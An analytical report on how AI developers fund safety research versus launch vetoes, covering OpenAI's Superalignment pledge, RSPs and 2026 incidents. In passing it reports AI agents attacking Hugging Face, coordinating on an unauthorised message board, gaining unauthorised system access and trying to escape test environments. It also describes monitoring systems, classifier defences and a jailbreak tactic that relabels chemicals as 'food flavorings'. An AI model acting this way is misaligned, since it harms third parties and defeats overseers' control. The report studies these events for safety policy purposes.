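| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The team would have received 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading of the pledge as under the least generous. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" counts against the most generous reading, although newspaper readers could easily have understood the pledge that way. Under every other reading, the team would have ended with less than 1 percent of the company's capacity, even if OpenAI had delivered every unit on time.

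Tripling is a realistic rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that spending on compute grows about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Capacity can grow faster than spending when chips deliver more computation per dollar. If capacity grew fourfold a year, 20 units would be 0.3 percent of it in the fourth year.

Superalignment existed for about ten months, so only the table's first column applies to the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent. That share is far below the 20 percent required under the first reading and well below the 5 percent required under the second. It fits only the reading in which most of the compute would arrive at the end, which nobody could have tested before the pledge's fourth year, beginning in July 2026. OpenAI therefore missed its pledge under any reading that promised the team steady support.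 Even if most of the compute was meant to arrive at the end, OpenAI dissolved the team more than two years before the remainder would have been due.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for much more than OpenAI's pledge, which was one company's offer to one field of research. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Science published in May 2024, the 25 researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They argued that developers could not solve the open problems simply by training bigger models, and that some might need breakthroughs. They didn't know whether technical work could solve the problems in time, but they thought more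 research might make progress because few people had worked on many of them.

The proposal fills some of the gaps in OpenAI's pledge. It covers a continuing share of a company's budget, so the amount would grow with the company, and the money could pay for people as well as chips. But it is a call for action rather than a draft contract, and it names no auditor for companies' safety spending and no penalty for spending too little.

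It also covers a very wide range of work. One group of topics includes the supervision of systems that can produce false but convincing output, models' inner workings, their behaviour in unfamiliar situations, bias, and the inclusion of different populations' values. Another includes tests for dangerous capabilities, assessments of risk in society, and defences against misuse. A company could spend much of its third on testing and safeguards for its next release, work it might have to pay for anyway.

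Suppose a company has 100 units of research spending and puts 6 into long-horizon safety research, 8 into testing models before release, and 20 into making models more honest and dependable, which customers also want. If it counts all three as safety, it spends 34 percent on safety and has already met the target without moving anyone to a new project. Dean and Larsen would count the last 20 units as capability research, because they put compute in that category if it improves a model's capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Under that rule, the company spends at most 14 percent on safety.

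Neither definition is obviously right. Training on people's ratings of answers is a standard alignment technique, but it also makes models more useful. Superalignment's automated researcher would also have had uses beyond safety, since a system that can do alignment research as well as a human could probably do other AI research too. Dean and Larsen's rule stops companies from passing off product development as safety work, but it excludes safety research that happens to improve a product. The rule in the Science paper includes that research but doesn't stop companies from passing off product development as safety work. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or runs one. Deciding whether an experiment is safety research, however, requires understanding its purpose and likely results.

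### What developers disclose

Anthropic published the most specific figure in September 2026. During one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In the AI-driven part of that research and development, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and warned that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. For example, a theorist working on how to check a stronger system may need very few chips.

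Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation as examples of the safety work. Because evaluation is included, the 6 percent may cover tests for the next launch. A single week is also weak evidence about a full year, since a large evaluation before a release could raise the share and a large training run could lower it.

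The 6 percent can be roughly converted into dollars using Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, out of $8.95 billion spent on compute in total. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million, or 4 percent of the total. This calculation assumes that the July week was typical and that both sources use roughly the same definition of research and development. The 4 percent is close to the 5 percent of all compute that Gan assumes for safety research at a company developing AI at full speed.

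Anthropic has been less open about its budget. A draft prospectus did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The company also does not explain how it divides compute between training, research and customers, Tom's Hardware reports.

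Anthropic published its share partly because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). So far, the public has only the company's own estimate. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures from inside. This would provide the checking that OpenAI's pledge lacked. However, Anthropic has not guaranteed the 6 percent, so if the evaluators found a lower share next year, the company would not have breached a guarantee.

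No other frontier developer appears to have published a comparable share. The best available figure for staff comes from Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, for which Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, counted people in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI after the companies declined to supply their own numbers. Glass.ai identified 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 percent, using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

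The count is rough because Glass.ai included people on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that pay outsiders to find faults, but would have missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number, because safety work is spread across its main teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also considered their figures too low, but none of the three companies offered an alternative figure.

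### The case against fixed shares

Even a company that cares about slow research might reasonably refuse to guarantee it a fixed share of compute. Compute grows much faster than the supply of people who can use it well. If Cedar's capacity triples every year, its 8 percent will be 27 times as much compute in the fourth year as in the first, while its programme still has 20 posts. Some of the extra capacity would probably go to experiments that the researchers consider marginal, or sit idle while other teams wait for chips.

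Cedar could lend out idle compute, provided the programme's head could recall it at short notice. Without that right, the programme would be in Superalignment's position, asking executives for processors that a product team was already using. A guarantee could also let the programme trade some of its compute for more posts, which would suit theoretical work better.

Money and chips cannot produce good ideas on demand, though. A field with 50 promising projects might run out of them long before it had spent a third of the industry's research budget. Superalignment had more ideas than compute to test them, which is some evidence against this worry, but it worked at a smaller scale and doesn't show that safety researchers across the industry could use a third of the total well. AI systems may ease the shortage of people, since Anthropic rates its Claude model as able to lead 26 percent of its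 AI research and development work. But Claude still works under human oversight, and somebody has to decide which problems it should work on.

Nobody knows how much a given amount of compute improves safety, so any particular percentage guaranteed to safety research is hard to defend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model in which safety research gradually reduces the risk of catastrophe. At the productivity the model assumes, a company that put all its compute into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the risk. If the true productivity is less than 57 percent of the assumed value, a company could not keep both a promise to hold risk below a set ceiling and a promise to meet a development deadline.

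Gan gives a partial answer to the objection. In a related model, a regulator that commits to a constant share before it knows how productive safety research is loses little compared with one that knows in advance. This no longer holds when safety work also advances capabilities, because that changes what the regulator gives up by setting a given share and which choices are open to it. The result also assumes that compute reliably produces knowledge, but a long-horizon programme may spend three years on an approach that fails.

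A separate safety team can also become isolated from the engineers who train new models. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI said that it had merged the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this could be useful but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Closer contact could give safety researchers earlier access to new models and make their findings easier to use. The merger also removed the only team whose compute anyone could have compared with the 20 percent.

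Relabelling is the most serious problem, because the incentive to relabel grows with the size of the guarantee. Managers gain little by disguising ordinary work to fill a 2 percent share, but a share of one third would affect a large part of the company's research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they have classed as non-capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each uses. A product team's experiment that had been misclassified could then appear on the public list. Dean and Larsen also want companies to make these disclosures through channels that carry legal penalties for false statements.

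They concede that their basic scheme would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, an auditor could confirm that a company had roughly met a one-third target, but not whether one that claimed a 6 percent share, like the one Anthropic measured, was doing any safety research.

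## Why the two are often taken for one

People often confuse launch vetoes with guaranteed research funding even when nobody is trying to mislead them, though companies can also relabel safety work on purpose. The two share a vocabulary, and sometimes the same office handles both. A veto is also much easier to see than a budget, and at OpenAI the main events in the history of both happened within a few months of each other.

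### One word for different work

"Safety" can refer to a test that takes an afternoon or a problem that takes ten years, and "alignment" is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains why the company slowed some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It calls alignment research "central to our mission" and says the company is investing in it aggressively. But most of the work it describes is for models already in training or about to be, such as improving the reward models that score a model's behaviour during training and teaching models to report honestly on what they have done. It gives no figure for alignment research and does not indicate how much of that research looks further ahead.

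In the same post, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. Three years earlier, the company had pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to research on superintelligence. Readers who remember both figures might wrongly conclude that OpenAI has now kept its pledge, or that it now devotes 40 percent of its compute to safety.

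In the monitoring system, a detector inspects the model's internal activity each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs of data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Since 7 August 2026 it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

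| | Pledge of July 2023 | Estimate of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of what? | The compute OpenAI had secured by then | The inference compute that the system monitors |
| Purpose | Research on controlling future AI systems | Catching dangerous behaviour in current models |
| Kind of figure | A promise | An estimated running cost, which varies by workload |
| Effect of company growth | None, since the total was fixed in 2023 | The cost rises as the company runs more monitored work |

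The percentages can't be added because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a company had 50 units of compute in 2023 and has 1,000 in 2026. A fifth of the 2023 total is 10 units. If the company monitors 200 units of inference in 2026, the monitoring uses another 40. Together they take 50 units, or 5 percent of the company's 2026 compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with real numbers, because OpenAI has published neither total.

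Comparing the percentages that go to monitoring and research doesn't help either, because a lower percentage for monitoring can be an improvement. If engineers invent a detector that needs half as much compute, the company gets the same protection with less compute. If managers halve a research reserve, however, the researchers have less to work with. A company that stopped all its monitored runs would spend nothing on monitoring them, but this wouldn't show that it had abandoned safety.

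Journalists have blurred both figures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first reported the monitoring estimate correctly, as a share of the monitored workloads, but then wrote of "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to monitoring. Even if OpenAI monitored everything on a cluster, each 100 units of workload would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take a sixth of the total. In 2023, a South China Morning Post headline described the research project as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Readers of either article could have concluded that a fifth of the company's machines were working on safety, although one figure was a monitoring estimate and the other a research pledge.

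### One office with both duties

Anthropic's RSO approves launches and also checks whether the company's safety policy has enough resources, so an outsider could easily assume that the officer also protects long-term research. OpenAI's SSC could have given the same impression when it began, because some of the people who advised on releases also ran safety research or testing. According to OpenAI, the committee's first members included John Schulman, the head of alignment science, and Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness.

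That overlap seems to have ended at about the time the committee gained its veto. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Schulman had left OpenAI by late August 2024. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) listed four members of the strengthened committee in September: Kolter, the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. None of them worked in OpenAI's laboratories, so the committee had lost its direct link to the research teams.

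In July 2026, OpenAI combined the two kinds of work again, this time at executive level. Its head of safety was leaving, and the company replaced the role with an executive in charge of both research and safety teams, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The technology news site CTech quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the wider restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

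There are good reasons for such a merger. The Next Web notes that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them. But outsiders lose a separate team to watch, as they did when OpenAI merged Superalignment into its wider research organisation. The executive's budget could double without any of the increase going to research that takes longer than a product cycle.

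### Why vetoes get more attention

A company can announce a launch veto in one sentence, and a newspaper can report it the next day. When the SSC gained its power to delay launches, Morris explained the change in a few paragraphs that readers could follow without knowing anything about chips or budgets. Outsiders knew the committee had this power, though they could not see whether it was used.

OpenAI's research pledge was just as easy to announce but much harder to check. Kahn published his account of the team's missing compute more than ten months after the pledge, when the team no longer existed, and he had to rely on anonymous sources.

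More recent outside checks also concentrate on models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
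- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training.

The assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and they can talk to the staff responsible, which is far better access than any journalist has had. But none of their assignments covers how OpenAI divides its staff or compute, so they could do all of them well without learning whether a five-year research programme had lost half its chips.

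OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the assessment plan, covers a model's progress from the research environment through internal use to public release. Research that isn't tied to a particular model has no obvious place in that sequence.

### The sequence of events at OpenAI

Jan Leike announced his resignation from OpenAI's Superalignment team on 17 May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. On 28 May, it announced a safety committee, the SSC. By September, Morris was describing the SSC as the successor to an "original" safety board that Altman had dismantled, and counted Leike and Ilya Sutskever among that board's members. This treated the research team they had led as an earlier version of the launch committee, but the team had no part in approving launches under the plan OpenAI announced in 2023.

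OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other teams, while adding to its controls on models.

| Date | Teams | Controls on models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | OpenAI creates the SSC, which can only advise |
| September 2024 | OpenAI creates a mission alignment team | The SSC gains the power to delay launches |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands its AGI readiness team | No change |
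| October 2025 | No change | Two states obtain commitments that let the SSC halt a release |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI disbands the mission alignment team | No change |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts research and safety under one executive and reportedly splits up its Preparedness team | OpenAI restricts models' use of tools in research after the Hugging Face attack |
| August 2026 | No change | OpenAI announces a training slowdown and wider monitoring |
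| November 2026 | No change | OpenAI announces the four outside assessors |

The closures in the middle column affected different kinds of work, so the number of closed "safety teams" is a poor measure of what happened to long-horizon research. The Next Web lists Superalignment, AGI readiness and Preparedness as three safety structures that OpenAI has taken apart, but only Superalignment existed to do long-horizon research. The AGI readiness team dealt with how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most work. The Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, which is evidence needed for a release decision. The mission alignment team promoted OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity and had seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission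 alignment team*.

OpenAI also denies the Financial Times's report that it disbanded the Preparedness team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company still had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, but disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

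Within about four months in 2024, OpenAI closed its long-horizon team and gave a new committee the power to delay launches. This shows that a company can strengthen its launch veto while disbanding a dedicated research team. Someone who knew only about the committee would have had no reason to suspect that the team was gone.

They don't show that the research stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Goldman that some of Superalignment's remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He also estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. This is one person's estimate, made four months after he resigned, and it covers more than one team. If it is roughly right, OpenAI kept just over half of these researchers.

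The SSC's veto cannot have taken resources from Superalignment, because the committee received that power four months after the team was disbanded, and the team's compute shortage began even earlier. Superalignment's troubles may instead have led to the committee. Leike's public criticism gave OpenAI a reason to show that it took safety seriously, and a new committee was a quick way to do so. But when OpenAI announced the committee, it also said that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which someone would have to evaluate, so either motive could explain the timing.

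### The case for treating them together

There is also a serious argument for linking the two, because a release decision can only be as good as the science behind it. If the available tests can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when watched, a committee can follow every procedure and still approve a dangerous launch.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, made this point when he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a letter in The Atlantic, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he argued that current tests cannot guarantee models will behave safely after deployment, and called for new science to ensure they do so when nobody is watching. Robinson was attacking a company he had just left, but few people have seen the evidence behind its launches more closely.

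Research on distant problems has also helped with current ones. Goldman reports that some of the most effective ways of controlling existing language models, for example to stop them from writing malicious software, came from researchers mainly concerned with future AGI.

Release decisions will depend even more on research if companies review models earlier. In September 2026, Altman wrote that policies such as the Preparedness Framework had focused mainly on deploying finished models. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now also prepares a "safety case", a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so OpenAI has to predict how training will change the model's behaviour instead of testing it. Predicting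 this well requires a better understanding of training than testing does.

A conscientious veto holder therefore has good reason to want slow research to succeed. But wanting this doesn't supply researchers or chips, and the holder can decide on a launch without the research. If the evidence is weak, the holder can block the launch or allow it with tighter monitoring, and neither choice obliges the company to pay for a better theory. The holder can also hope that somebody else will pay. OpenAI planned to share Superalignment's results widely, including for use on other companies' models, so a rival's committee could have benefited from the work without its own company spending anything.

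Launches can also come faster than long-horizon research produces results. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI averaged about one every three and a half months. At that pace, a company would launch about 17 models during a five-year research programme. If a veto holder discovered at the first launch that the tests were inadequate, and persuaded the company to start such a programme the same day, they would still have to decide on all 17 without its final results.

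## How a launch veto can bring resources to safety research, and to which kind

A veto holder could delay any of those 17 launches, and every delay would cost the company money, so the company has a reason to pay in advance for safety work that would satisfy the holder. This makes the veto a forcing function, a requirement that gets an organisation to do work it would otherwise postpone. A launch veto can bring a lot of money and staff to safety, but mostly to work that produces results within the next few launches.

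### The forcing-function argument

Birch is the invented company with only a launch veto. Without that veto, when its testers found that its model could help with a chemical weapon, its executives would have weighed the harm a filter might prevent against the work of building it, which would take 30 engineers ten weeks. They could only have guessed at the harm, most of it would have fallen on strangers, and the engineers had other work to do. The executives might well have decided against the filter.

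With the veto, Birch can't sell the model until the filter works, so it loses sales every day it waits. If a month's delay costs $200 million, a day costs about $6.6 million. Another 30 engineers, at $1 million a year each, would cost about $5.8 million over the ten weeks, so they would pay for themselves if they brought the launch forward by a single day. The product team used to compete with the safety engineers for staff, but now it wants them to have more. Birch's executives can also expect next year's model to be better at chemistry, so they have a reason to start on next year's filter before anyone has tested that model.

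METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made this argument in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop building or deploying stronger models until those protections improved. METR credited much of the design to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and thanked Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for help with the framing. The post argued that such a policy does not replace safety work, because a developer that adopts one has to make its protective measures work before it can build more dangerous models. METR counted alignment research among these measures, along with information security and the refusal of harmful requests.

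METR also considered the extreme case of an AI system that could cause human extinction. Adequate protection might require major advances in the basic science of AI safety, which could take a long and unpredictable time. A developer might commit to an indefinite pause until the science had advanced far enough. The company's future products would then depend on slow research, so its executives would have a strong reason to pay for it. This is the strongest case for using a veto to fund long-horizon work.

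The same post weakened that case by suggesting an exception. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anyone planning a five-year research project would have to allow for the company using this exception before the project finished.

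### The safeguard Anthropic built

Anthropic issued its first RSP that same month. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 post, the company had hoped the policy would act as "an internal forcing function" by making important safeguards a requirement for launching and training new models. Anthropic concluded that this had worked, and credited the policy with the company's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse.

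The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 deployment standard was aimed mainly at people with fairly modest resources and expertise who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic developed the classifiers to meet that standard. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says it did so at reasonable cost.

We can't know whether Anthropic would have built the classifiers without an RSP, though it might have done so to protect its reputation. Other companies have since deployed similar classifiers, but some of them had also adopted policies like the RSP, so their example doesn't settle the question. The order of events does fit Anthropic's account. The policy came first, a research paper on the classifiers followed in January 2025, and the safeguards took effect four months later.

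That paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about acceptable content. Under these rules, the model may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled toxic chemicals. They used the rules to generate artificial examples and trained the classifiers on those examples. Jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safety training, succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded model but 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers running.

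Attackers still found weaknesses. For example, they got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless by itself. Engineers responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50 percent more compute. They then added a first stage that uses little compute, a probe that inspects the model's internal activity as it writes and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that the finished system uses 40 times less compute than the question-and-answer classifier alone.

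Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the finished system with the first version. The comparison is rough because the company tested the two on different models and against different attacks.

| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of requests |
| Results of attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
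| Universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions | One | None found in 1,700 hours of testing |

If a company spends $1 billion a year running a model, the first version of the classifier would add $237 million to that bill, and the newer one, which uses less compute, would add about $10 million. Once the company can't sell a model without a classifier, every improvement in the classifier's efficiency saves money for as long as the requirement lasts. The requirement can therefore give the company a reason to keep funding research after the first launch.

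Anthropic says the probe also builds on slower work, the company's interpretability research. Engineers who had to meet a launch requirement used knowledge that other researchers had already produced. Executives who noticed this might fund more interpretability research, but it doesn't show that the requirement paid for the earlier work. Jan Leike, who used to lead Superalignment, is one of the newer paper's 27 authors, so people who have worked on long-horizon problems can also contribute to release-driven ones.

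A company can also build a good safeguard and fail to switch it on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report. The need to launch gave the company a stronger reason to protect the product it sold than to check its contractors' conversations.

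### A rule for what a veto would fund

A simple funding rule shows why the classifiers were an easy choice and a five-year programme would not be. It is an illustration, and real companies don't necessarily decide this way. The company funds a project if

**chance it works × months of delay avoided × cost of a month's delay × discount for waiting × chance the veto still binds then**

comes to more than the project's cost.

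The discount is there because a company would rather have money now than later. If it expects its investments to earn 30 percent a year, a dollar in five years is worth 1/1.3⁵ of a dollar today, or about 27 cents. The last factor is the chance that, when the project finishes, somebody will still be able and willing to block a launch that lacks its results.

In the table, a month's delay costs $200 million and each project costs $20 million.

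| | Four-month safeguard | Five-year programme, veto certain to bind | Five-year programme, veto unlikely to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it works | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Delay avoided | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Discount | None | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Chance the veto still binds | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Value to the company | About $280 million | About $32 million | About $6.5 million |
| Decision | Fund | Fund | Reject |

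The safeguard is worth 14 times its cost. Discounting it over four months would lower its value only to about $257 million. The five-year programme is worth 1.6 times its cost if the veto is certain to bind, but only about a third of its cost if the veto has a one in five chance of binding. It breaks even if that chance is about 62 percent. A veto needs about a 91 percent chance of surviving each year to have a 62 percent chance of lasting five years.

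A more patient company would reach the same decision. At a yearly discount rate of 10 percent, the programme would be worth about $75 million if the veto were certain to bind, but only $15 million if the chance of its binding were one in five. A veto will lead a company to fund distant research only if the people who control the budget expect the veto to last.

Anthropic's experience suggests that such commitments might not last five years. A researcher who started a five-year programme when the company issued its first RSP would finish in September 2028, but Anthropic dropped its general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in February 2026, after 29 months. One case isn't enough to estimate a probability, but it makes a 91 percent chance of surviving each year look optimistic. The SSC's power at OpenAI has firmer legal protection, but the committee has no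 written test for a halt, so a researcher can't tell what it will demand in 2031, even if it still has its full authority.

A stricter veto could offset some of this doubt. If the five-year programme avoided two years of delay instead of six months, it would be worth about $129 million if the veto were certain to bind, and about $26 million if the chance of that were one in five. The company would then fund the programme despite the low chance that the veto would last. This is a milder version of METR's extreme case.

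A stricter veto also gives the company more reason to abandon it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the protections it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the level at which those protections would have applied. The requirements that could have made slow research most valuable to the company were therefore among those it was least willing to enforce alone.

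Anthropic now relies partly on public goals to create the same pressure. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, many of which require people across the company to work together. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress, but it can still launch a model if it misses a goal. In the funding rule, the much smaller cost of a bad grade would replace the $200 million cost of a month's delay.

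Anthropic also wants the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", which makes it hard to include a research result with a 10 percent chance of success. The company can still promise to begin such research, since it controls whether a project starts. One of its goals is to launch "moonshot" projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems. A similar goal for alignment could help start a long-horizon programme but wouldn't protect its budget in later years.

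### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores that other companies may share the benefit. Suppose half of the $200 million a month is business that would go to rivals. If researchers publish a result that brings every company's launch forward, their own company won't win that half back. The five-year programme would then be worth about $16 million, less than its cost, even if the veto were certain to bind. The safeguard would still be worth $140 million. Executives may therefore prefer to keep research secret or wait for someone else to pay for it.

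There may also be cheaper ways to get a launch approved. Birch could, for example, spend $1 million on a report arguing that its model is just below the danger threshold. If the report has a 30 percent chance of persuading the veto holder and would avoid two months of delay, it is worth $120 million, or 120 times its cost, compared with 14 times for the safeguard. Birch could also launch the model to fewer customers, remove the features that caused concern or ask for an easier test. None of these approaches would produce a better filter or theory.

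Ambiguous evidence makes such a report easier to write. Anthropic found its thresholds much less clear in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic says it was cautious in such cases and added the safeguards. A company under more commercial pressure could have used the same uncertainty to argue for launching without them.

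Anthropic also supported a large laboratory study of how much its models could help with biological work. The results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Under the funding rule, research that ends after a launch avoids no delay to that launch, however useful its findings are. The study had difficulty keeping up with new models even though it was much shorter than a five-year programme and bore directly on an existing safeguard.

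Other omissions make the rule undervalue slow research. A successful theory of how to check stronger systems could speed up many launches. If the theory avoided six months of delay on each of two launches, its value would roughly double, to about $65 million under a veto that was certain to bind. But if the veto had a one in five chance of binding, the theory's value would be about $13 million, still less than its cost.

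Companies also have reasons to fund safety research that have nothing to do with a veto. Their executives may fear a disaster, their best researchers may insist on doing the work, or the results may improve the product. Research funded for these reasons isn't a benefit of the veto, although the reasons may determine whether a programme exists at all.

### Where the resources went in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 offer a rough test of the rule. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Both companies then put more resources into safety. No veto holder is known to have ordered this, but managers at both companies stopped some work and set conditions for restarting it. Those conditions worked much like a launch veto, because every week spent meeting them delayed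 research the companies wanted.

OpenAI's most immediate changes were in security. Its engineers began to isolate programs that run code written by models, cut risky work off from the internet, and use the company's own models to look for weaknesses. Many computing jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first, which may have helped long-horizon researchers get back to work sooner, although it didn't give them a larger share of compute.

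Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost" in making the changes, but the company gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of its internal work, and it has estimated what the monitoring costs to run. The case for this was unusually strong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that OpenAI had not been running monitors on those evaluations. In the funding rule's terms, extending a tool that already works has a high chance of success and brings results almost at once.

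The company's new alignment work was also closely tied to the incident. In the cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they used during the attack. OpenAI therefore expanded its use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also began building exercises that train models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI said many of these advances were already going into its next generation of models. It said general techniques against unforeseen kinds of misalignment remained its priority, but didn't say how much staff or compute it was putting into them.

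One item might have supported longer-term research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. This could mean basic research on models' internal workings or monitoring models' written reasoning, for which OpenAI separately announced a large increase in compute. Neither account says how much compute would go to research that doesn't support a current model.

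Anthropic's largest transfer of staff came before the incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team had concluded in early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer, before Anthropic reported the incidents.

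After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects models trying to escape from a test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to better-isolated systems and asked outside testers to follow stricter rules. These measures all protected tests that Anthropic wanted to restart within weeks.

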